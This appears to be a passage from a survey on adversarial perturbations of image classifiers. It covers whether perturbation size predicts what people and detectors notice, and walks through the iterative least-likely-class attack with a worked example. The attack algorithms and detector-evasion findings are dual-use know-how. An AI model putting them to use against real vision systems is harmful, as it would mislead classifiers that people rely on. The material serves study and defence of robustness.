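LPIPS also inherits a weakness from the networks inside it, because an attacker can attack the measure itself. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies. They kept only sets in which all the human raters agreed on which copy looked more like the reference. They then perturbed the preferred copy until the measure favoured the other one.

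LPIPS with AlexNet matched people's judgments on 92.4% of the unattacked sets, compared with 79.7% for L2. Projected gradient descent, limited to an L∞ of about 4 out of 255, reversed 78% of the correct LPIPS rankings but only 24% of the correct L2 ones. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the LPIPS rankings. LPIPS was thus among the easiest measures to attack, even though it normally matches people's judgments best. This weakness varies between measures. DISTS, which is also built on network features, was about as accurate as LPIPS before the attack, but projected gradient descent reversed only 21% of its correct rankings.

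Ghildyal and Liu reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and judged the perturbations invisible by looking at them and by their small root-mean-square error, but no participants confirmed this. The attack also increased the LPIPS distance, so a nearly invisible change received a large score. An attacker trying to stay under an LPIPS limit needs the opposite, a visible change with a small score. LPA searches in roughly this way, looking for any change that fools the classifier within an LPIPS limit, and people noticed its images more often than PPGD's at every limit.

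### Images seen on their own

In most of the settings discussed earlier, such as a guarded gate or an uploaded photograph, the viewer has no original to compare with. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *SCOOTER*, with 346 participants recruited online through Prolific. Each person rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The untouched photographs came from a hand-checked set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. The researchers screened out people who failed a colour-vision test, a comprehension test, or at least two of six attention checks hidden among the pictures.

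The six attacks were supposed to look natural rather than stay within a norm limit, and several of the papers that introduced them had relied on that natural appearance. Three change an image's colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and NCF gives each region colours drawn from real scenes. The other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. All six targeted a ResNet-50 classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which makes small perturbations much less effective.

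Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether attacks were imperceptible, because a lack of evidence that people can tell the difference doesn't show that they can't. To pass, the average ratings of real and altered images had to lie within 0.2 points of each other, a margin based on how much the ratings of real images varied between random groups of participants. For every attack, the difference was far larger than this margin.

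| Attack | Images that fooled the classifier | Mean human rating, altered | Mean human rating, real | Mean GPT-4o rating, altered | Altered images GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
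| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. People were also less sure of the untouched photographs when the altered ones were subtler. Real images scored between 0.9 and 1.03 when shown with four of the attacks, but 0.59 with AdvPP and 0.72 with ACA. Participants in those two groups also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Whether an image looks altered therefore depends partly on the other images the viewer has just seen, and no measure of the image alone can account for that.

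Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with how imperceptible it is. In their data, however, the attacks that fooled the classifier more often tended to look more obviously altered. The rank correlation was about 0.83, but six attacks are too few to confirm the pattern.

The study also compared people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. It rated every real image and all 6,924 altered ones on the same scale, one image per request. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to most altered images from four of the six attacks. It did poorly on the other two, which people also found hardest. Its average rating for AdvPP was on the "real" side, while the human average was on the "modified" side. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a cheap first check, since a full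 set of images costs about $5 to rate, versus about £215 for a human study. Newer models may perform differently.

Automated quality scores were even worse at predicting what people notice. The researchers combined seven measures that compare a whole collection of altered images with the collection of real ones, and the resulting ranking was almost the reverse of the human one, with NCF, which people found the most obvious, in first place. The number of images may partly explain this. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 photographs and AdvPP on about 240, and a small collection can easily look unlike a large one even if every picture in it is excellent. The result is therefore weaker evidence about individual images than it first appears.

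*SCOOTER* shows that removing norm limits did not make these attacks invisible. Fazlija and colleagues did not test images with small norm-limited perturbations, so their results don't establish how people would rate them. The researchers also told participants to look for alterations, so unsuspecting viewers would presumably miss more.

### Whether people still name the object

The studies most often cited to show that perturbations do not bother people test whether people can still recognise the content. *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, by Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, describes a crowd study in which Papernot and colleagues (2016) altered about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits. The attack fooled a neural network 97% of the time, while people classified 95.3% of the altered digits correctly. This shows that the digits remained readable, but not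 that people failed to see the changes, because people can read a digit even when it is visibly altered.

Harding and colleagues gave each participant three tasks: typing the digit they saw, saying whether two pictures showed the same digit, and rating how similar two pictures were on a scale from 0 to 10. One group of 300 people saw images from Papernot's attack, which changes the pixels that most favour a target class until the network gives that class, and another 300 saw images from the fast gradient sign method. The researchers measured perturbation size by L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

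| | Papernot's targeted attack | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| Average L1 size | 54 | 296 |
| Unaltered digits named correctly | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Altered digits named correctly | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Altered digit matched to its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |

In this comparison the untargeted attack made the larger changes, but this doesn't show how choosing a target affects perturbation size, because Papernot's targeted attack stops as soon as it succeeds, while the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. The larger perturbations made digits harder to read, but they also covered the whole image instead of a few pixels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of pattern.

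Within the targeted attack, perturbation size did not predict naming or matching, but it did predict similarity ratings, which fell by 0.021 points for each unit of L1. Over the range people saw, from 14 to 100, that is a drop of about 1.8 points out of 10. People noticed the larger changes but still read the digits correctly.

Perturbations of nearly equal size can also differ in how legible they leave an image. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) show two altered versions of a handwritten 3 that are almost the same distance from the original in three norms. The distances are 10.95 and 10.88 in L1, 2.69 and 2.67 in L2, and 1.0 and 0.99 in L∞. One version is nearly unrecognisable, while the other is easy to read. Hameed and György made the readable one by searching for an image with a high SSIM, and it scores 0.58, compared with 0.39 for the other.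 The judgement of legibility is their own, but it concerns a single digit that readers can inspect in the paper.

A perturbation can also push people towards a particular wrong answer, at least when they have little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by high-contrast random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations influenced their choices. The researchers had built them to fool ten networks together, after blurring the input the way the eye blurs the edge of its view, in the hope that the effect would transfer to people.

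Elsayed and colleagues set the L∞ size of their perturbations at 32 out of 255, large enough for people to notice but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the right animal. To check that size alone did not cause any errors, they also showed pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size by any of the usual norms and looks like the same kind of noise. On two networks they had not used to design the perturbations, the original perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. In another condition, people chose between two classes for a picture that belonged to neither, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of them. Both answers were wrong, so reduced visibility could not explain a preference for the perturbation's target.

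### How far size works

Perturbation size predicts what people notice most reliably when the attack and the image stay the same. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people noticed each of the seven attacks more often as it grew, and no result described here contradicts that ordering. The size at which people start to notice a perturbation depends on how they view the images. Participants who could switch back and forth between images noticed the fast gradient sign pattern on the panda at an L∞ of 4. When people saw each image for one second with a blank in between, they called only 11% of pairs different at a limit of 4, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. The photographs and attacks also differed between the two studies, so viewing conditions may account for only part of the gap.

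Comparisons between attacks are much less reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues found that pixel norms give very different distances to kinds of change that people notice about equally often, such as recolouring and shifted pixels. LPIPS brings those distances much closer together, so it is better for comparing the average image from one attack with the average from another, though it is not a safe limit on an attack that can search for the metric's weaknesses.

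There is little evidence on how visibility compares between images. Under the hypothesis, each photograph can have its own threshold, so perturbations of the same size need not be equally visible on two photographs. In the data of Sen and colleagues, the thresholds for comparable patterns were close. People noticed scattered red dots at 57.5 on the panda and 62 on the cat, and the whole-image pattern at 9.5 on the panda and about 8.5 on the macaw. But these are only three photographs, all of animals, and the thresholds might be quite different for a plain sky or a crowded street. Laidlaw and colleagues used many more photographs, but their percentages pool all the photographs and viewers.

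When an attacker changes only the target class and keeps the same attack and image, conditions are close to those in which perturbation size best predicts what people notice. Harding and colleagues ran the closest direct test, a targeted experiment whose images covered all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit. Combinations that needed larger changes received lower similarity ratings, which supports the view that the alteration is easier to see when the target requires a larger change. However, the test used small handwritten digits and varied the source digit as well as the target. On photographs, a new target can also change where the perturbation falls and what it looks like. The scattered dots and the cat's eyes show how much those differences can matter when the size stays the same.

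## Does perturbation size predict what automated detectors catch?

The second step of the argument replaces the human viewer with a program. *Defense-GAN* (2018) gives the usual reasoning that a larger ε looks attractive to an attacker but makes the noise more likely to be discernible and the attack more likely to be detected. Signal detection theory, which engineers use, for example, to find a radar echo in static, gives an idealised case in which this is exactly true.

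### A known pattern in known noise

Suppose a program must decide whether an image contains a perturbation $\delta$. It knows $\delta$, and it knows the scene exactly, apart from camera noise. The noise affects each pixel value independently and follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best method is to subtract the known scene from the image and correlate the remainder $r$ with the pattern:

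$$T = \sum_i \delta_i r_i$$

If there is only noise, $T$ is 0 on average. If the perturbation is there too, the average is $L_2^2$. The standard deviation is $\sigma L_2$ in both cases. The program's sensitivity, written $d'$, is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations:

$$d' = \frac{L_2^2}{\sigma L_2} = \frac{L_2}{\sigma}$$

If half the images are altered and the program sets its threshold midway between the averages, it classifies 69% of images correctly when $d'$ is 1 and 97.7% when $d'$ is 4.

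A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each value by 1 out of 255, the L2 size of the change is the square root of 150,528, or about 388. With noise of 5 levels, $d'$ is about 78, and the program will practically never be wrong. A person may see nothing, because the noise in each value is five times the change, but the program adds up a little evidence from every value. Even if the attacker changed only 400 of the values by one level each, the program would still be right 97.7% of the time.

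L2 size therefore predicts detection perfectly in this case, and no other property of the pattern matters. Real detectors do worse, partly because they don't know the pattern. An attack computes a new one for each image and network, so the detector has nothing to correlate with. It could measure the total energy of the remainder, $\sum_i r_i^2$, instead. For an image with $n$ values, the sensitivity is then roughly

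$$\frac{L_2^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2n}}$$

which is about 11 in the example. That is still plenty, but it depends on knowing the noise level very precisely. The perturbation raises the average squared remainder from 25 to 26, and so would a 2% error in $\sigma$. Size now enters as a square, so halving the perturbation leaves only a quarter of the signal. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) found the same scaling in a working detector. Its test statistic shifts in proportion to ε², and it missed fast gradient sign images with an ε of 0.0001.

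Real detectors also don't know the scene. They have to distinguish a perturbation from the ordinary variety of photographs, which is much larger than camera noise and far from independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Photographs differ a great deal in their coarse structure and much less in their fine grain. If the component at each spatial frequency $k$ varied independently, with a Gaussian distribution and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the sensitivity to a known pattern would be

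$$d' = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{|\hat\delta_k|^2}{\sigma_k^2}}$$

where $\hat\delta_k$ is the part of the perturbation at that frequency. A perturbation at frequencies where photographs vary by 500 would have to be a hundred times as large as one where they vary by 5 to be equally detectable. Doubling a given pattern still doubles $d'$, but two patterns with the same L2 size can differ enormously.

### Detectors trained on altered images

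In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to an image classifier, using the activations of one of the classifier's inner layers as input. They made adversarial versions of the classifier's 45,000 training photographs and trained the second network to tell them from the originals. They tested it on an even mix of altered and original photographs, so guessing would score 50%.

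On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues used L∞ budgets from 1 to 4 out of 255. Attacks with larger budgets generally fooled the classifier more often and were easier to detect. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for every attack that cut it below 10%. Metzen and colleagues judged the changes invisible to people at all of these settings.

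They repeated the test on ten ImageNet classes with VGG16, another widely used classifier. Detection accuracy was at least 85% except against an iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400 on the 0 to 255 scale, where the detector did no better than guessing. At VGG16's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget is almost the same as changing every value by one level, which the ideal detector above would catch with a sensitivity of 78. The perturbation was also detectable in practice, because a detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the smaller version 78% of the time. The first detector's training had therefore failed to find the pattern.

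That result was better than usual for a detector tested on smaller perturbations than it was trained on. Detectors trained on a small ε usually worked on larger perturbations from the same attack, but those trained on a large ε did poorly on smaller ones. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the same weakness in a similar detector network.

Other detectors also catch more attacks as the perturbation budget grows. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) tested a network that performs two vision tasks at once. The detector reliably caught perturbations with an ε of 8 or more, but projected gradient descent with an ε of 4 or less could fool the network badly without being caught. The paper suggests using more robust training against those smaller perturbations. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) weakened attacks by lowering ε and by cancelling a random share of the pixel changes.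 Detection rates fell as the attacks became less effective.

### Statistical traces

Steganography hides a message in a photograph by slightly changing its pixels, and steganalysis is used to find such messages. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as "a sort of accidental steganography", and *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) took up the idea by applying steganalysis to them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) made a similar proposal, on the grounds that researchers in steganalysis and image forensics have always faced opponents who try to evade detection.

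A typical steganalysis method predicts each pixel from its neighbours, keeps the prediction errors and counts how often certain combinations of errors occur. Subtracting the predictions removes most of the picture's content and leaves the fine detail, where photographs vary little and a small perturbation stands out, as the frequency formula would suggest.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, used a detector that computes the strength of each spatial frequency in each colour channel and passes the results to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. An earlier paper from the same group, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), found that AutoAttack's perturbations leave no obvious clues in the pixels but change the frequencies systematically.

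On CIFAR-10, the detector missed none of the AutoAttack images at the standard budget of 8/255. It missed 53% of the images from DeepFool and 43% of those from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which both minimize the perturbation. On these two attacks, its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was about 50%, roughly what guessing would give on an even mix of clean and adversarial images.

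The gap was wider at higher resolution. On versions of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack images, compared with 4.3% at 64 by 64. A possible explanation from signal detection theory is that doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, so an attack that changes every value by ε has twice the L2 size. DeepFool changes an image only as much as needed to fool the classifier, and the detector missed about half of its images at both resolutions.

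Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even a simple detector would stop it. They propose scoring an attack by the share of images that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. By that measure, DeepFool scored 53% on CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack scored zero, although both fooled the undefended classifier every time. The attacks differ in pattern as well as size, so size may not explain the whole gap in scores.

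### Why a larger perturbation can be harder to catch

Minimum perturbations escape detectors that look for traces in the image, but a slight disturbance can undo them. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector that uses this weakness. It runs the classifier on the image as received and on simplified copies, made by reducing the number of colour levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or averaging similar patches. If the classifier's probabilities change a lot, the detector flags the image.

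The detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Xu and colleagues used the largest score from several simplified copies and set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary images would exceed it. For ImageNet, the threshold was 1.21.

A larger perturbation can get a lower score. Suppose that the true class leads the target by 10 logits, that no other class matters, and that simplifying the image removes half of the perturbation's effect. An attack that shifts the gap by 12 puts the target ahead by 2, with a probability of 0.88. After simplification the shift is 6, so the target trails by 4 and its probability drops to 0.02. The score is 1.73, and the detector flags the image. A perturbation twice as large shifts the gap by 24 and puts the target ahead by 14. After simplification the target still leads by 2, so the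 score is 0.24 and the image passes.

Xu and colleagues' results on ImageNet show a similar effect. The Carlini and Wagner attacks in the table each search for a small change, as measured by one norm, that makes the model predict a chosen class. Xu and colleagues set that class to either the least-likely class or the "next" class, the one after the true class in the dataset's numbering.

| Attack | Average L2 size (0 to 1 scale) | True class restored by 2 by 2 median smoothing | Caught by the combined detector |
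|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 3.01 | 22% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 1.41 | 28% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.73 | 72% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, next class | 0.67 | 81% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, least-likely class | 1.03 | 84% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, next class | 1.31 | 75% | 97.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, least-likely class | 1.91 | 81% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, next class | 6.83 | 85% | 98.2% |
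| Carlini–Wagner L0, least-likely class | 9.08 | 85% | 100% |

The fast gradient sign perturbations were more than four times as large as the smallest ones in the table, but the detector caught them less than half as often. Smoothing rarely undid them, so the classifier tended to be wrong both before and after smoothing. The L0 attacks made the largest perturbations by L2, and the detector caught nearly every one because a median filter is good at removing isolated extreme pixels. The pattern of the change mattered more than its size. The detection rates come from only about 50 images per attack, and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Xu and colleagues also tuned the attacks to make the classifier confident in its wrong answer, so even the smallest perturbations may be larger than the minimum needed to fool it.

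In all three Carlini–Wagner attacks in the table, targeting the least-likely class took a larger perturbation than targeting the next class, and the detector caught slightly more of the images. For the L2 attack, the difference was about four images. Perturbation size is probably not the only reason. With the L∞ attack, the classifier was less confident in the least-likely class (81.4% on average) than in the next class (90.3%). Reducing the colours to 16 levels per channel also restored the true class more often for least-likely-class images (79%) than for next-class images (66%). The larger perturbations were therefore easier to undo, which also happens when a camera photographs least-likely-class images, as the next section describes.

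A later detector, from *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), separates the two effects of size. It gives each image two scores and isn't trained on any attacks. For the first score, small networks reconstruct the activations of a classifier's earlier layers from its last hidden layer. The score is high if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For the second, the detector applies mild transformations to the image and measures how much the classifier's output changes relative to its internal activations. The formula gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

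As the perturbation budget grows, the first score generally gets better at detecting attacks because larger perturbations disturb the network's inner layers more. The second often gets worse because larger perturbations can also make the wrong answer more stable. Whether a larger perturbation is easier to catch therefore depends on which of these effects the detector measures. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, Yun and colleagues found that the inner disturbance grew abnormally between at least one pair of neighbouring layers for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images altered by harmless transformations.

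### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that attackers who knew about them could defeat all ten. Six were less effective than previously believed even against attackers who did not know about them.

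Two of the ten detectors were networks trained on altered images. On MNIST, they caught at least 98% of perturbations made without regard to the detector, which averaged about 2.05 in L2 size. Attackers who knew the detectors succeeded every time with perturbations about 10% larger, averaging 2.26 and 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was less than 5%. Metzen and colleagues had already found the same problem in their own detector. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, with an L∞ budget of only 1 out of 255, reduced detection almost to chance. Retraining the detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%.

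*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect failures like these. Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance ε on an image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within ε of $x$. He shows that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations half that size without flagging anything.

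The classifier works as follows. Given an image $\hat{x}$, it runs the detector and uses the detector's answer if there is one. If the detector flags $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector does not flag, and gives that image's class. Now suppose an attacker made $\hat{x}$ by moving $x$ a distance of at most ε/2. The search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself is in range. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

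$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Since $x'$ is within ε of $x$ and the detector did not flag it, the detector must have classified it correctly, which means the new classifier is also right. Tramèr proves a similar result in the other direction, so robust detection and robust classification are equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computing time.

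The search would take far too long on a real network for this classifier to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, though he concedes that nobody knows for certain. If he is right, an extraordinary claim about a detector deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about a classifier.

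Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% against L2 perturbations of up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. Detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. On CIFAR-10, one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at an L∞ distance of 8/255, and one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255.

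Under Tramèr's definition, the budget is the most an attacker may change each value, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can still choose to change values by only 2. A detector's guaranteed accuracy therefore cannot rise as the budget grows. The claim in *Adversarial Training* that attacks with bigger budgets are easier to detect makes sense only for an attack that uses its whole budget, as the fast gradient sign method does.

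If the perturbation budget is large enough, there may be nothing abnormal to detect. One of the 14 detectors was supposed to work on MNIST at an L2 distance of up to 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could replace many digits with genuine images of another class.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

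Researchers now test whether a detector still works on attacks and datasets it has not seen. *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each image to 51 statistics describing its frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and gives them to simple classifiers. It reports robust detection that does not depend on a particular network. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) detects attacks from the responses of models that process both images and text. Its detector was trained only on projected gradient descent images but still performed well on four other attacks, including AutoAttack. Detection differs from GPT-4o's task in the previous section, which was to rate how altered a picture looked.

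A detector that reads a network's internal activations may stop working when the network changes. *GraphRectify* (2026) tries to solve this by transferring detectors from one network to another. Its final tests use attacks that try to fool both the classifier and the detector, and the work on response profiles also includes a test against attackers who know the detector. But *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks and fail once attackers take its score into account, and that detection can remain as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

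False alarms limit what these detectors can do, even against uninformed attackers. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its detector's threshold to flag 2% of clean images and tests it on equal numbers of clean and altered images. If one upload in a thousand were an attack, a detector with that false-alarm rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack, even if it caught every attack.

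## How does the least-likely-class attack work?

A least-likely-class attack tries to make a classifier give one chosen wrong answer, the one it considers least likely. The best-known example is the iterative least-likely class method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2016 alongside the basic iterative method to avoid trivial errors. An untargeted attack is good enough for MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are clearly distinct. But ImageNet's thousand classes include many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, which look so alike that confusing them does little harm.

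Kurakin and colleagues expected the least likely class to be very different from the true one, so that the network would, for example, classify a dog as an aeroplane. They said this was usually true of a well-trained classifier but did not measure it. A later section examines whether it holds.

### The algorithm

The attacker runs the network once on the unaltered image $x$ and picks the class with the lowest probability:

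$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

This target stays fixed, even if another class becomes less likely during the attack. The attacker then repeats the step

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y_{LL}))\big\}$$

This is the basic iterative method with two changes. The loss $J$ is computed for the target class, and the update subtracts the step instead of adding it because the attacker now wants to lower the loss.

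The clipping step works on each pixel value separately. If the original value is $x_i$ and the step proposes $v$, the result is

$$\min\big\{255,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; v\}\big\}$$

With a budget of 16, a value that starts at 250 can fall to 234 but can only rise to 255.

The attack uses the same step size of 1 and the same number of steps as the basic iterative method, so a budget of 4 gives 5 steps and a budget of 16 gives 20. With a budget of ε, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ε steps, and the attack runs for a few more. Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps by rule of thumb so that the image could reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too slow.

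Many values change direction during the attack and end up well inside the limit. But the method only keeps the perturbation within ε and does not minimize it further. The attacker takes every step even if the network outputs the target class early on. Wiyatno and colleagues therefore overstate what the method does when they write that it aims for dramatic errors "while minimizing input perturbations".

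### A worked example

Suppose an image has just two pixel values, and a network sorts images into huskies, malamutes and aeroplanes. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the two values, let the logits be

$$z_{\text{husky}} = 6.1 - 0.6a + 0.5b, \qquad z_{\text{malamute}} = 5.3 - 0.6a - 0.5b, \qquad z_{\text{aeroplane}} = 0.9a$$

The unaltered image shows a husky, and the network assigns probabilities of 69% to "husky", 31% to "malamute" and about 0.2% to "aeroplane", so the target is "aeroplane". Raising $a$ always makes the target more likely. Lowering $b$ reduces the husky score and raising it reduces the malamute score, so the attacker gains most by moving $b$ in the direction that reduces the higher of the two scores. With a budget of 4, the attack takes five steps.

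| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Husky | Malamute | Aeroplane | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0 | Husky |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.9 | Malamute |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 | Husky |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 | Malamute |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | Husky |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | Aeroplane |

At the fifth step, the rule gives $a = 5$, which clipping reduces to 4. The other value has moved back and forth and ends only 1 away from its starting value. An attacker who would accept any error could have stopped after the first step, when each value had changed by 1.

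On the same image, the basic iterative method instead ends at $a = 4$ and $b = -4$, because raising the loss for "husky" always means lowering $b$. The logits there are 1.7, 4.9 and 3.6, so the image is classified as "malamute". A single step of size 4 towards "aeroplane" leads to the same point, because the best direction for $b$ at the start is down. The one-step attack therefore causes an error but does not produce "aeroplane".

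### Lost labels and reached targets

The fullest results come from a second 2016 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly, which was about 78% without an attack.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
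| One step towards the least-likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class method | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The earlier paper also found that the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most of the same images even when ε was fairly small. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or less for all further experiments because the attacks already succeeded often at that size, and because they judged that people would see such perturbations as slight noise, if at all. That judgement about people was optimistic, since participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues said the images differed in about two in five altered pairs at half that limit.

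Kurakin and colleagues then drew a new random sample of 102 images for each attack and budget. At a budget of 16, the network classified 36.3% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 28.4% under the basic iterative method and 1.0% under the least-likely-class method. With samples this small, the gap between the first two could be due to chance, but the least-likely-class result is far below both.

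In these results, the attack with the hardest target reduced accuracy the most at the same limit on perturbation size, but this doesn't contradict the claim that forcing the least likely answer takes a larger perturbation. Accuracy measures only how many images the network still classifies correctly. If an attacker tries to get a husky classified as "aeroplane" and the network classifies it as "malamute", accuracy falls even though the attack missed its target. The results therefore don't show how often the network gave the least-likely class. They also don't show the minimum perturbation needed, because every attack had the same limit.

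Carlini and Wagner tested an iterated sign attack on Inception v3. They took 1,000 correctly classified images, tried 100 random target classes on each, and searched for the smallest ε at which the attack reached each target. They label the hardest of the 100 targets "least likely", although it need not be the class with the lowest probability. For that target, the attack succeeded on 98% of images, with an average L∞ of 0.03, or about 8 levels out of 255. For the easiest target, it succeeded on every image, with an average of 0.004, or about one level. A budget of 16 levels is therefore about twice the average needed for the hardest target, and more than most images required. A one-step attack never reached the hardest target at any perturbation size.

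At a budget of 2, the targeted attack could change each image much less. It left the true class among the network's five most likely answers for 49.3% of images, compared with 43.1% for the basic iterative method.

The basic iterative method has a weakness that makes the least-likely-class method look better by comparison. It left about a quarter of all images correctly classified even at a budget of 16, yet Carlini and Wagner's attack found a wrong class about one level away, on average, from every image they tried. The surviving images probably had errors within the budget that the untargeted rule failed to find. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe one way this can happen. When a network gives the true class a probability near 1, the gradient of the loss for that class is nearly zero, and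 a computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. The loss for a very unlikely target avoids this problem because its gradient vanishes only when the target's probability approaches 1. It is uncertain whether this happened with Inception v3.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations would still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed the original and altered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light. A program then used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to locate and crop the pictures, which it passed to Inception v3. The researchers did nothing to make the perturbations more robust, and they deliberately did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance.

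The "destruction rate" is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classified correctly again in the photograph. An attack was successful if the network classified the image correctly before it and wrongly after it. The last column of the table comes from a second test, which used only images where the network was at least 80% sure of its wrong answer.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, confident errors |
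|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class method | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

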